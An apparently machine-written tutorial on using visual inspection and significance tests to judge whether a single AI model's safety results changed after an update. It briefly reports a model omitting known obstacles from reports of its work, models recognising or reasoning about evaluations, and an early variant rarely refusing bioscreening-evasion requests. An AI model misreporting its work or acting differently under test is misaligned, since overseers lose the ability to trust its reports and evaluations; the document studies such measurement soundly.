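# Visual inspection and significance tests for judging whether one AI model's safety behaviour has changed

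## Judging whether one model's behaviour has changed

Visual inspection and significance testing are two ways of deciding whether a single subject's behaviour has changed. Both use a series of measurements from before and after some event. In visual inspection, a trained person plots the series and judges the graph by stated criteria. In significance testing, an analyst calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in the data. Psychologists, special educators and clinicians have argued for decades over which method deserves more trust when the subject is a single child, patient or laboratory animal.

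The same choice between visual inspection and significance tests now arises for AI models. Developers replace or adjust a language model every few months, sometimes more often, and each time someone has to judge whether the new version is less safe than the old one. The model is a single subject, and its scores on a safety test vary from day to day even when nobody has changed it.

### What a per-model safety result consists of

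A safety evaluation gives a language model a fixed set of prompts or tasks. The model responds once to each, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each response as safe or unsafe. One pass through the set is a run, and the rate of unsafe responses in each run is one point on a graph.

One run is rarely enough, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models to pick a word, four times each. Twenty-seven of them answered "serendipity" at least once, and the word made up 41 per cent of all the answers, so those 27 models gave it only about two-thirds of the time on average. A safety prompt near the edge of what a model will refuse can likewise get a safe answer one day and an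 unsafe answer the next.

A phase is a series of runs under one condition. Phase A is the baseline, and phase B follows the change. The change may be a new version of the model, a fine-tune (further training on a narrower set of examples) or a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's words).

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, using GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the baseline. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the new model as OpenAI's frontier model for the hardest projects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the company's summary that the new model performed much like the old one on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its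 work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the release's safety document, has a separate page on "Blocker Deception".

That summary draws two conclusions from noisy scores. "Similar" would be wrong if the tests were too coarse to detect a real decline, and "more likely" would be wrong if the omissions were more frequent in the new model's runs only by chance. Mowshowitz takes even the similar scores as a sign of decline, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and OpenAI did find more signs that the new model recognised when it was being tested. Neither a graph nor a significance test can correct for that, because both cover only behaviour under evaluation.

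Some changes in a model's behaviour are obvious without a significance test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that, with its external safety filters switched off, rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading biological screening. The testers told OpenAI and received an updated variant, which refused every request.

Most comparisons are less clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the earlier GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent, in which the model received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. How strongly a halving rules out chance depends much more on the number of flags than on the number of tasks. A fall from 400 flags to 200 would leave little doubt that behaviour had changed, but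 a fall from 8 to 4 could easily be due to chance.

A comparison also needs the same prompt set and scoring in both phases. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the naming and substance of a section on models that reason about how graders will score them. Such corrections are healthy, but if the definition of a behaviour changes between two measurements, a difference in the scores could come from the model or from the new definition, and no later analysis can separate the two.

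### Why an average over many models does not answer the question

The usual remedy for noisy measurements is to collect more subjects. A researcher could apply the same change to forty models and average the results to learn whether a method of safety training tends to work, but a developer could not use that average to determine whether one particular model had become less safe.

Parikh's results show that an average across models can hide how individual models behave. In one of his studies, models answered yes or no to questions about 20 decisions between two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Each question came in a neutral form and in a form that invited agreement by ending with "right?". Across 45 models, the effect of adding "right?" ranged from 32 percentage points more agreement to 32 points less. The average of those two extremes is zero, which describes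 neither model. When Parikh used "maybe?" instead, agreement rose above the neutral form in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average, so the average gave at least the direction of the effect correctly for every model. Telling these two situations apart requires looking at each model individually.

Medicine has the same difficulty. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) distinguishes the average treatment effect, taken over many people, from the individual treatment effect, which is the difference between one person's outcome with a treatment and the same person's outcome without it. Patients usually care about the individual effect, but it cannot be observed at any given moment because the person either takes the treatment or does not. A study of one person therefore alternates treatment and no treatment over many periods to get an average effect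 for that person.

A developer who has kept the old version of a model can test both versions on the same prompt at the same time, whereas a doctor can't observe a patient before and after treatment at once. Outsiders have less control because they reach most models through a company's servers. Parikh warns that providers update models and serving settings without notice, so either may change during a baseline period that appears stable.

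### How single-case research came to rely on graphs

The experimental method of studying one subject at a time owes most to the American psychologist B. F. Skinner. In the 1930s he placed single rats in a chamber with a lever connected to a pen, which stepped upward at each press as paper moved beneath it. The slope of the line showed the rate of pressing, so an experimenter could watch it settle, change the conditions, and see whether the slope changed too. Murray Sidman, whose *Tactics of Scientific Research* (1960) became the standard defence of the method, had pointed out some years earlier that a group's average curve need not resemble any member's curve. If ten rats each learn a task abruptly, but on ten different days, their average rises gradually. In 1968 Donald Baer, Montrose Wolf and Todd Risley set out a programme for applying the approach in schools and clinics, where researchers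 kept using graphs.

Such a study is now called a single-case design, an experiment that measures one subject repeatedly under different conditions so that the subject serves as its own control. The textbook chapter *Single case designs* reproduces an example from a study of 12 people who stuttered. Researchers counted stuttering during a baseline, then while the speakers heard their own voices at an altered pitch, then afterwards. In the two records in the chapter, stuttering falls steeply when the altered sound begins at the five-minute mark, stays low for some minutes and then drifts back up. The baseline shows how much each speaker's stuttering varied without the altered sound, and the initial drop lies outside that range.

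Visual analysis means judging such a record by stated criteria. An analyst considers, among other things, how high the points lie in each phase, whether they were already rising or falling before the change, and how soon they moved after it. A visual rule fixes the procedure in advance, so that the same features of the graph always lead to the same verdict, "change" or "no change".

A clear jump on a graph may have been caused by something other than the change being tested. In *Single-Case Design Technical Documentation*, Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues (2010) set standards for the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's reviewer of educational research. They regard other events at about the same time as typically the most serious threat to any series of this kind. An AB design, with one baseline and one change, does little to rule them out, since a new teacher may have arrived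 in the same week as the new reading programme. They therefore required at least four phases for designs of this type, as in ABAB, where the researcher introduces the change, withdraws it and introduces it again. They also asked for three demonstrations of the effect at different points in time, though they conceded that the number three was a convention of the field with no formal basis.

Withdrawal is often easy with language models, because a developer can remove a system prompt or load the previous version, and the effect of the change should disappear. It is more awkward in education, because a child cannot deliberately unlearn a skill.

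### Significance tests and their two errors

A significance test assumes that the change made no difference. The analyst then calculates the p-value, which is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, customarily 5 per cent, the analyst calls the result significant and concludes that something changed. People often mistake the p-value for the probability that nothing changed.

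One of Parikh's smaller results is convenient for seeing the arithmetic. He gave coding agents instructions that contradicted the documentation in front of them and counted how often they went along without mentioning the contradiction. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three replies out of six when it ran inside Google's own command-line program, and in six out of six inside another program, OpenCode. Suppose the program makes no difference. Then the three replies that did not go along silently could have fallen anywhere among the twelve. There are 220 ways to place three replies among twelve, and in 40 of them all three land on the same side, 20 for each program. The p-value is 40/220, or 18 per cent. By the customary threshold the result is not significant. (The calculation treats the twelve replies as independent of one another, which repeated trials of the same task may well not be.)

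That does not mean the surrounding program has no effect on the model. A test can report a change that isn't there, or miss one that is. The false alarm rate is how often a method reports a change when there is none (a Type I error). When the test's assumptions hold, the threshold caps this rate, usually at 5 per cent. Power is how often the method reports a change of a given size when the change is real. No threshold guarantees power, because it also depends on the size of the change and the amount of data.

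In the Gemini example, the test's power is very low. Suppose the model really does go along silently half the time in one program and always in the other, which is a large difference. With six replies from each, the test reaches significance only if the first program yields no more than one silent reply. The chance of that is 7 in 64, or about 11 per cent, so the test would miss the difference nearly nine times out of ten.

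*Single case designs* gives more detail on the case where a patient practises one set of words but not another, and each word is then scored right or wrong. Its figures come from 1,000 simulated data sets for each combination of sample size and effect.

| Real difference between the two sets | Words per set | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | 40 | 81% |
| 20 percentage points | 80 | 80% |
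| 10 percentage points | 100 | 38% |
| 10 percentage points | 200 | 66% |

Successive versions of a model often differ by ten points or fewer, and a hundred prompts is a respectable size for a safety test. A test of that size can miss a real difference that small, so "no significant difference" is weak reassurance after a single run of each version. The exact power also depends on how frequent the behaviour is to begin with.

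A p-value also depends on the statistical model the analyst chooses. Daza recounts a self-experiment in which a researcher wore a glucose monitor over eight three-day periods and went short of sleep on some nights but not others. The planned analysis found that lost sleep raised blood glucose slightly, with a p-value of 0.023. After the team adjusted the model for other influences, the same measurements gave a p-value of 0.66.

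Visual analysis is open to the same two errors, since a person looking at a graph can see a change that is not there or miss one that is. Analysts can set the false alarm rate of a significance test in advance, at 5 per cent for example, but they have to measure the rate for visual analysis.

### An invented data set

A developer runs one model through a fixed set of 100 safety prompts eight times, installs an update, and then runs the model through the same prompts eight more times. The invented figures below are the number of unsafe responses in each run.

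| Phase | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 | Run 7 | Run 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (before the update) | 12 | 10 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 11.5 |
| B (after the update) | 15 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 19 | 16 | 16.25 |

The graph plots the number of unsafe responses in each of the sixteen runs, in order, with a vertical line between the eighth and ninth runs to mark the update. Before the update, the counts zigzag between 9 and 14 and end at 11. The first three counts after it are 15, 17 and 14. The rest range from 15 to 19, peaking in the second-last run and ending at 16.

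The update may have made the model less safe, or it may have had no effect, and the higher counts came from chance or from a server change in the same week. A developer who wrongly blames the update will rework a harmless improvement, while one who wrongly clears it will give users a model that misbehaves on about five more prompts in every hundred.

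## What a visual analyst looks for, and what it means for a language model

A visual analyst would judge the graph of those sixteen counts by six features, which Kratochwill and colleagues set out for the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) in 2010. Level, trend and variability describe the points within one phase, while immediacy, overlap and consistency compare one phase with another. Researchers developed these criteria on children and patients, who remember earlier sessions. A language model under test usually has no memory of earlier sessions, in which case trend and immediacy lose most of their meaning.

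### The six features

Level is the mean of the points in a phase. In the invented data, it is 11.5 unsafe responses per run before the update and 16.25 after it, a rise of 4.75. Some analysts prefer the median because one extreme run cannot change it much. The medians here are 11.5 and 16, so the choice makes little difference.

Trend is the slope of the straight line that best fits the points in a phase, usually the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope is about -0.12 unsafe responses per run in phase A and +0.21 in phase B, both close to flat. Analysts look at trend because a series that was already moving would probably have kept moving even without the treatment. Kratochwill and colleagues imagine a pupil who leaves her seat 20 times on the first day, 19 on the second, and so on down to 11 on the tenth. If a treatment with no effect begins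 after the fifth day, every later count is still lower than every earlier one. The invented data do not have this problem, because the baseline slopes slightly downward and the later counts are higher.

Variability is the spread of the points around the phase's mean or trend line. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a point from the mean. The standard deviation is about 1.6 in phase A and 1.7 in phase B. By a common rule of thumb, a phase is stable if at least 80 per cent of its points lie within 25 per cent of the median, and in both phases every point does. Stability matters because the analyst has to project the baseline forward to estimate where the points would have gone without the update.

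Immediacy is the change in level between the last three points of one phase and the first three of the next. The last three counts before the update average 10.7 and the first three after it average 15.3, a jump of 4.7. Manolov (2026), in *A tutorial for software options to aid in assessing functional relations*, suggests also checking this by extending the baseline trend line to the first run after the update. The extended line reaches 11.0 and the line for phase B starts at 15.5, a jump of 4.5. An immediate change is more convincing than a delayed one because fewer other events can have happened between the update and the change.

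Overlap is the extent to which the points of one phase fall in the range of the other. The simplest index is the share of phase B points beyond the most extreme point of phase A. Seven of the eight B counts are above 14, the highest A count, and the eighth equals it. One odd baseline run can ruin this index. If the 14 had been a 19, no B count would have exceeded it.

The non-overlap of all pairs, which Parker and Vannest proposed in 2009, is less sensitive to a single odd run. The analyst compares every A point with every B point, counts the pairs in which the B point is higher, adds half of each tie and divides by the number of pairs. The invented data have 64 pairs and a total of 63.5, which gives 0.99. With the odd baseline run of 19, the index would still be 0.88. Under Parker and Vannest's guideline, values between 0.65 and 0.92 are a moderate effect, so 0.99 is more than moderate.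 Once the phases no longer overlap, however, the index stays at its maximum of 1.00, whether the new counts are around 17 or around 70.

Consistency is how closely phases under the same condition resemble each other and how reliably the effect repeats each time the condition changes. The invented data contain only one phase per condition, so an analyst cannot judge consistency from them.

In the invented data the other five features point the same way, but in real records the features often conflict. Manolov describes Ian, a child with an acquired brain injury whose therapy targeted everyday goals such as brushing his teeth. For toothbrushing, the non-overlap of all pairs was 0.80, a moderate improvement. Yet when Manolov projected the baseline forward with a band for its variability, every later point fell inside the band, which indicates no change. Two standard ways of fitting a trend line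 also gave different answers on whether Ian was already improving before therapy began. Someone who chose a feature after seeing the graph could have reported whichever result they liked, and Manolov advises researchers to name the most important feature before they collect any data.

### Four steps and three demonstrations

The WWC panel arranged the features into a four-step procedure. The reviewer first checks that the baseline has a predictable pattern, and then examines the level, trend and variability of every phase. Next, the reviewer compares neighbouring phases, and counts an effect if the points in the later phase differ from the projected pattern of the earlier one by more than one would expect. Finally, the reviewer checks whether the whole record contains at least three such effects at three different points in time.

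The panel's example is a record of a child's tantrums, measured as the share of ten-second intervals in which one occurred. Over the 11 sessions of the first baseline, the share ranges from 50 to 75 per cent and drifts upward, so the reviewer would expect it to stay between 50 and 80 per cent without treatment. The tantrums drop well below that range when treatment starts, return when it stops and drop again when it resumes, and each of these three changes counts as a demonstration of the treatment's effect. Only one point, at 10 per cent, overlaps with a neighbouring phase.

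A study with three demonstrations and no failures received the rating "Strong Evidence" if two certified reviewers agreed. A study with three demonstrations and at least one failure received "Moderate Evidence", and one with fewer than three demonstrations received "No Evidence". The panel set no number for "more than one would expect" and left that to trained reviewers, who can be wrong. Some researchers use arithmetic instead, as in the conservative dual-criteria method, which counts the points beyond two projected lines.

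The invented data would pass the first three steps. Each phase has eight points, where the panel wanted at least five, the baseline is stable, and the counts rise at once and barely overlap. The record would still rate as "No Evidence", because it contains only one switch. (Strictly, reviewers would have rejected an AB design before they looked at the graph.)

That rating is about whether the update caused the change. A server change in the same week could explain a single jump. To explain three, other events would have to coincide with each switch and move the counts in the right direction. A developer can stop after the third step to learn whether unsafe responses have become more common, but needs the fourth to conclude that the update caused the increase.

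### How the WWC stopped rating effects by eye

The WWC no longer uses visual analysis to decide whether a treatment worked. In *What's New in Version 4.1 of the WWC Standards and Procedures Handbooks?*, their slides for a January 2020 webinar, Valentine, Taylor and Caverly list the visual analysis of effects under "prior practice". Version 4.1 replaced it with the design-comparable effect size, which is the average change between phases divided by a standard deviation that includes variation both between subjects and within each subject. This puts the result on the same scale as an effect from a two-group study. The calculation needs at least three subjects. According to Manolov, the latest WWC standards still rely only on effect sizes and leave out visual analysis.

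Valentine and colleagues attributed the change to problems with combining studies. Under the old rules, single-case studies counted towards a treatment's overall rating only if there were at least five of them, by three separate research teams, with 20 subjects in total. Often there were too few. When there were enough, reviewers tallied the proportion of positive results, a method the WWC was replacing with weighted averages for group studies. The change is therefore not evidence on whether trained reviewers misread graphs. *Evaluating the design and evidence of single-case experimental designs* (2023) compares the old and new rules and reports no differences in how studies' designs were rated but notable differences in how their evidence was analysed.

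Some members of the original panel objected. In *Single-case design standards*, Kratochwill, Horner and colleagues (2021) recommended using visual analysis to verify that a study meets the design standards, and identified limitations of the new effect size. In version 5.0 of its handbook, the What Works Clearinghouse (2022) brought back part of that verification in numerical form. Reviewers use the non-overlap of all pairs to compare the last three baseline points with the earlier ones, to check whether the baseline was already moving in the expected direction. In a reversal design, they also compare the return to baseline with the first baseline. A study with a value above 0.85 in either check cannot receive the top rating. The WWC describes this threshold as "relatively arbitrary and novel".

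The invented baseline passes the trend check easily. When each of its last three counts is compared with each of its first five, the later count is higher in the equivalent of 4 pairs out of 15, or 0.27, so no rise was under way before the update. The check can still fail a baseline that has no trend. Ignoring ties, this would happen for about 7 per cent of the possible orders of eight runs.

The design-comparable effect size is of little use for a single model because it needs three subjects, and an average over three models would again hide what happened to each one. A developer could instead divide the change by the model's own run-to-run spread, which gives 4.75/1.64, or 2.9 standard deviations. It would be a mistake to compare this with the 0.25 standard deviations that the WWC called "substantively important" before version 4.1, because that threshold refers to the spread between people,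 not between repeats by one model.

### When the order of runs carries information

Trend and immediacy depend on the order of the points. A child's sessions have a real order, because the child grows, learns and gets tired between them. But if a language model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds) stay fixed and every prompt starts a fresh conversation, no run affects the next. If the servers and the grader also stay the same, the eight counts in phase A were equally likely to come in any order.

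Shuffling the invented counts within each phase leaves the means, standard deviations and overlap unchanged, but the slope of phase A could fall anywhere from -0.64 to +0.64, and the jump at the update anywhere from 1.7 to 8.0. If the order of the runs is arbitrary, the observed jump of 4.7 is only a second estimate of the difference in level, based on six of the sixteen available runs. An analyst who cites both the rise in level and its immediacy is then counting the same evidence twice.

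Order does matter when the model, or something it carries with it, changes over time.

| Subject | Is the order of runs real? | Can it return to baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, fresh conversation for each prompt | No | Yes |
| Model on a provider's servers | Possibly, if the provider changes something | Only while the provider still offers the old version |
| Copies saved during training | Yes, by amount of training | Yes, by loading an earlier copy |
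| Agent that keeps notes between tasks | Yes | Only if its notes go back too |

Providers may change a model without notice, as Parikh warned, so an outsider should record the time of every run. If the counts had jumped at the sixth run, three runs before the announced update, the timing would have suggested another cause. A change can also lack immediacy because the provider moves its users to the new version in stages, which would produce a gradual rise even though each version is steady.

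The measurement can drift as well. Kratochwill and colleagues warn of "observer drift", in which the people who score behaviour slowly change their definitions. A grader that is itself a language model can change abruptly if its provider updates it. If a developer knows that the weights of the model being tested have not changed, a steady upward trend in the baseline probably comes from the grader or the server.

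Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Because checkpoints are saved in sequence, a rising trend across them may mean that training is making the model less safe, and a sudden jump may coincide with a new batch of training material. Unlike a teacher, who can observe each school day only once, a developer can test each checkpoint as often as needed to separate a trend from noise.

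Some agents, which are programs in which a model carries out multi-step tasks, keep notes from one task to the next. Earlier runs can then affect later ones, much as pupils improve at a test by taking it repeatedly. A new system prompt might also take effect slowly, as notes written under it accumulate. Under the 2010 procedure, a delayed effect is weaker evidence unless the researcher predicted the delay, so a developer who expects a delay should record that prediction beforehand.

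### Level, variability and overlap in a model's scores

Level, variability and overlap ignore the order of runs, so they carry over to a model without memory. Each needs some care.

A level is only as reliable as the scoring behind it. When people score behaviour directly, the What Works Clearinghouse asks for a second observer on at least 20 per cent of the data points. The two observers must agree at least 80 per cent of the time, or reach 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. For rare behaviour the 80 per cent standard is nearly worthless, because graders can almost meet it by chance. If two graders each label 11.5 per cent of responses unsafe, entirely at random, they will both choose "safe" 78 per cent of the time and "unsafe" about 1 per cent of the time, and so agree on almost 80 per cent of responses. Their kappa would be about zero, so a developer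 should use kappa or a similar measure.

A child's record varies with sleep, mood and much else, while a model's varies largely because its words are chosen at random. The developer can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. At the lowest temperature, the model nearly always picks the most probable word, so repeated runs are nearly identical. The WWC accepts a phase of only three points if they are all the same, because another would add no information. From a fourth identical run of a model, the developer would learn almost nothing more about these 100 prompts, and nothing about the prompts left out of the set, which will include most of what users type.

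The stability rule, which requires 80 per cent of results to lie within 25 per cent of the typical value, fails when unsafe responses are rare. If each of 100 prompts has a 2 per cent chance of an unsafe response, the typical count is 2, and only a count of exactly 2 lies within 25 per cent of it. That happens in about 27 per cent of runs, so a model would look unstable even if its underlying rate of unsafe responses never changed.

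Overlap depends heavily on how many prompts make up a run. Suppose an update raises the unsafe rate by one percentage point, and the rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, as in the invented baseline. The non-overlap of all pairs would be about 0.67, at the bottom of the moderate band. With sixteen times as many prompts of the same kind, the standard deviation would shrink to 0.4 points and the index would rise to about 0.96, even though the model's behaviour changed by the same amount. Overlap measures how clearly two phases separate, so a developer still needs the difference in level to know how much less safe the model has become.

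### Going back to baseline

Consistency gains most from the move to language models, because a change to a model is easy to withdraw. In people, the effects of even a reversible treatment linger. In the glucose study that Daza describes, two nights of normal sleep followed each short night to let its effect wear off. A model with fixed weights and no memory returns to its baseline as soon as the change is withdrawn, provided that the server settings and the grader are the same as before.

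For the invented data, that would mean adding a second A phase and a second B phase. If the update raised the counts, they should fall to around 11.5 under the old version and rise again to around 16 under the new one. If they stay near 16 under the old version, something other than the update is responsible.

Switching between versions takes so little effort that a developer can alternate them from run to run instead of using long phases. Single-case researchers call this an alternating treatments design. The WWC's top rating requires at least five data points per condition. It also allows no more than two in a row under the same condition, unless the researcher has randomised the order without restrictions. A server fault in the middle of such an experiment would affect both versions about equally. Randomising the order also makes a randomisation test possible.

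Comparing a new version with scores saved last month loses this advantage. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Questions and Answers About Changes in WWC Version 4.1 Standards and Procedures* treats time as a confounding factor in a similar case, where researchers compare this year's third-graders with last year's, because new policies, staff or tests may have arrived in between. A developer can avoid the problem by rerunning last month's model today.

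The original baseline cannot always be restored. An outsider cannot return to a version that the provider has withdrawn. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a developer who did not keep a copy of the old ones cannot recover them. Training the model in the opposite direction produces a third model, which may differ from the first in ways that the test set does not cover. With an agent, removing a system prompt leaves behind the notes that the agent wrote under it, so the second baseline is a different condition from the first.

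For changes that cannot be undone, Kratochwill and colleagues recommend a multiple baseline design, in which the researcher follows several series at once and introduces the change at a different time in each. Each series should shift only after the change is introduced in it. With a single model, the series could be three kinds of unsafe behaviour, each with its own fine-tune at a different date. The weakness is that training against one behaviour can alter the others. Under the 2010 rules, a study could rate no higher than "Moderate Evidence" if one series shifted when the researcher had treated only another.

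Ian's record shows why an untreated series is useful. Manolov set 0.65 as the lowest non-overlap value for a success. Of the three goals the therapists worked on, only toothbrushing passed, at 0.80; the others scored 0.42 and 0.44. The fourth goal, an untreated control, also passed, at 0.66, which makes the improvement in toothbrushing much weaker evidence that the therapy worked. A developer could add the same safeguard by tracking a behaviour that the update should not affect.

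### The case for judging by eye

Defenders of visual analysis regard its insensitivity as a strength. Donald Baer argued in 1977 that people who judge by eye overlook weak effects, so a field that relies on graphs accumulates treatments whose effects are large and dependable. A significance test, given enough data, will also detect differences too small to matter.

How far this argument applies to AI safety depends on which mistake is worse. A preference for large effects is sensible when choosing among improvements, because a school that overlooks a slightly helpful reading programme loses little. But it is poorly suited to detecting harm, because a developer who overlooks a slight rise in unsafe responses passes it on to every user. In the invented data, a rise of half a response per hundred would be less than a third of a standard deviation, so nobody would see it on the graph, but it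 would matter a great deal if the behaviour were helping someone make a weapon.

The argument that visual analysis keeps the individual pattern in view is stronger. The 2010 panel wanted readers to see the subject's raw data and help interpret them. Suppose the counts after the update had been 11, 12, 11, 12, 21, 21, 21 and 21. Their mean is 16.25, the same as in the invented data, so comparing averages would give the same rise of 4.75. Anyone looking at the graph would see that the counts didn't change at the update but jumped four runs later. For a model on a provider's servers, the timing of that jump is probably the most important fact in the record.

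Researchers also value graphs because they can read them as the data come in and extend a phase until the behaviour settles. This is reasonable with a patient whose behaviour does settle. Repeated runs don't change a model that has no memory, so there is nothing to wait for, and a developer who ends the baseline when the last three runs happen to be low creates part of the jump that follows. Fixing the number of runs beforehand is safer.

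A graph of run totals doesn't show how a change is spread across prompts. The rise of 4.75 could come from about five prompts that the model used to handle safely and now always gets wrong, or from fifty prompts on which an unsafe response has become about ten percentage points more likely. The two cases need different fixes, and the developer can tell them apart by plotting the rate of unsafe responses for each prompt before and after the update.

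## Fixed rules for reading a graph

A visual rule quantifies the WWC panel's phrase "more than one would expect". The most studied rules of this kind are the dual-criteria method and its stricter variant, the conservative dual-criteria method, which Fisher, Kelley and Lomas published in 2003.

### Two lines and a count

To apply the dual-criteria method, the analyst draws a horizontal line at the baseline mean and a trend line through the baseline points, and extends both into phase B. The analyst then counts the phase B points that lie beyond both lines in the predicted direction. If the count reaches a threshold, the verdict is "change". In the conservative method, the analyst also moves both lines 0.25 baseline standard deviations in the predicted direction before counting, so points are less likely to lie beyond them.

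The thresholds below come from Swoboda, Kratochwill and Levin (2010), in *Conservative Dual-Criterion Method for Single-Case Research*, who adapted them from the 2003 article.

| Points in phase B | 5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9–10 | 11–12 | 15–17 | 22–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points needed beyond both lines | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

In the invented data, the predicted direction is upward because the developer is looking for harm. The baseline mean is 11.5 and a quarter of the standard deviation is 0.4, so the level line is at 11.9. The trend line, raised by the same 0.4, falls from 11.4 at the first run after the update to 10.5 at the last. All eight counts in phase B are 14 or more, so they all lie above both lines. The rule requires seven, so the verdict is "change".

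The trend line accounts for change that was already under way. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of a child whose contact with other children at recess increases during six days of baseline. Contact is above the baseline mean on all ten days of the programme that follows, but above the trend line on only six. The rule requires eight days above both lines, so the verdict is "no change". The trend line does not fully prevent false alarms. In *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021) added a trend to simulated data, and false alarms rose for every method they tried, including the conservative rule. Their baselines had only three or five points, which is probably too few to estimate a slope well.

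For a language model with fixed weights and no memory, using the trend line can make the verdict less reliable. Suppose the same eight baseline counts had come in ascending order: 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14. The mean and standard deviation are unchanged, but the shifted trend line now rises from 14.8 at the first run after the update to 19.3 at the last. Only four of the eight later counts are above it, so the verdict changes to "no change", even though the order of the baseline runs was due to chance. A developer who knows that the weights, servers and grader stayed the same during the baseline has good reason to use the level line alone, provided they decide this before seeing the data.

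### The significance test inside the rule

The thresholds come from the binomial distribution, which describes repeated coin tosses. If the update made no difference, each later point is assumed to be as likely to fall above a line as below it. The chance that at least seven of eight points fall above is then 9 in 256, or 3.5 per cent. For at least six of eight it is 14.5 per cent, which is too high, so the threshold is seven. These probabilities are p-values, so the conservative dual-criteria method is a significance test that the analyst carries out on a graph, and it depends on assumptions that the graph does not show.

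The most important assumption is that the points are independent. If successive points resemble each other (autocorrelation), eight points carry less information than eight coin tosses. In the extreme case, a server fault moves every run after the update by the same amount, so all eight points land on the same side of the line. The chance that they all land above it is then one half instead of 1 in 256.

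Swoboda and colleagues concede that the rule ignores autocorrelation. They also note that it combines two tests, one for level and one for trend, so a probability of one half per point is not appropriate. For these reasons they use the term "systematic change" instead of "statistically significant".

The baseline mean is also only an estimate, and a baseline that happens to be low makes all the later points look high at once. If both phases contain eight independent points from the same bell-shaped distribution, at least seven of the later points will lie above the baseline mean in about 7.6 per cent of cases, more than double the 3.5 per cent expected from coin tosses. Raising the line by a quarter of a standard deviation reduces the figure to about 3 per cent, which explains why such an arbitrary-looking shift works.

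The published thresholds also vary in strictness. By the coin-toss arithmetic, the chance of a false alarm is 3.1 per cent with five points, 7.3 per cent with twelve and 10.5 per cent with twenty-three, so a developer who collects many runs faces a more lenient rule. These figures are for an analyst who predicted the direction of the change. The chance roughly doubles for an analyst who would report either a rise or a fall.

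When the behaviour is rare, the error is in the opposite direction. If each of 100 prompts has a 2 per cent chance of an unsafe response, the average count is 2, but a run exceeds 2 only 32 per cent of the time. Seven such runs out of eight would almost never occur by chance, so false alarms practically disappear, but the rule also loses much of its power. Even if the developer knew the baseline mean exactly, the rule would detect a doubling of the unsafe rate, from 2 to 4 per cent, only about 41 per cent of the time.

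Fisher, Kelley and Lomas tested their rules on simulated series, where they knew which changes were real. The dual-criteria method gave too many false alarms when the points were autocorrelated, so they added the 0.25 shift. Both rules had much more power than two statistical methods for such series, which is the best early evidence that a simple count on a graph can outperform a formal test. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the conservative version kept false alarms at an adequate level, but only under the restricted set of conditions in the simulation.

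People can learn to follow the rule with little instruction. In the 2003 article, a short training session raised the share of simulated graphs that novices judged correctly from 71 to 95 per cent. *Using the Conservative Dual-Criterion Method to Teach Visual Inspection to College Students* (Stewart, 2006) compared the conservative rule with a traditional lecture on reading graphs. The lecture made no difference to the six students' performance, but the rule substantially improved it for all of them. Stewart and three colleagues published a training study of the rule in 2007. These training results give no information about the rule's own errors, which a well-trained student will repeat.

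### How many changes to require

Swoboda and colleagues extended the rule to ABAB designs by comparing A with B, B with the second A, and the second A with the second B. The analyst applies the rule to each comparison, reversing the predicted direction for the return to baseline. In one of their examples, a treatment meant to reduce a behaviour passes with all 10 points below the lines, then all 5 above them after withdrawal, then all 8 below them when treatment resumes. They call this extension an informal generalisation that still needs formal evaluation.

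The usual standard requires all three comparisons to show the effect, which greatly reduces power. If each comparison independently detects a real change 80 per cent of the time, all three will do so only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 per cent of the time. For the whole experiment to have 80 per cent power, each comparison would need about 93 per cent.

Lanovaz and Turgeon (2020), in *How Many Tiers Do We Need*, tested the standard on multiple baseline designs. They simulated 10,000 graphs, half with a real change averaging three standard deviations, and applied the dual-criteria method without the conservative shift. On a single series, the method had a false alarm rate of 7.7 per cent and a power of 80 per cent. With three series, the results depended on how many had to show a change.

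| Series that must show a change | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 3 | 21.5% | 98.2% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 1.7% | 88.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 54.2% |

Requiring two of three kept false alarms well below 5 per cent and still caught almost nine in ten real changes. Requiring all three removed the remaining false alarms but missed nearly half of the real changes.

An experienced person might do better than the rule, so Lanovaz and Turgeon hired two professors of behaviour analysis to judge 300 new graphs of three series each. The raters saw one series at a time, in random order, without knowing which series came from the same graph.

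| Judge | False alarm rate, one series | Power, one series | Power, 2 of 3 | Power, 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-criteria method | 9% | 74% | 81% | 47% |
| Rater 1 | 5% | 89% | 91% | 79% |
| Rater 2 | 2% | 69% | 75% | 40% |

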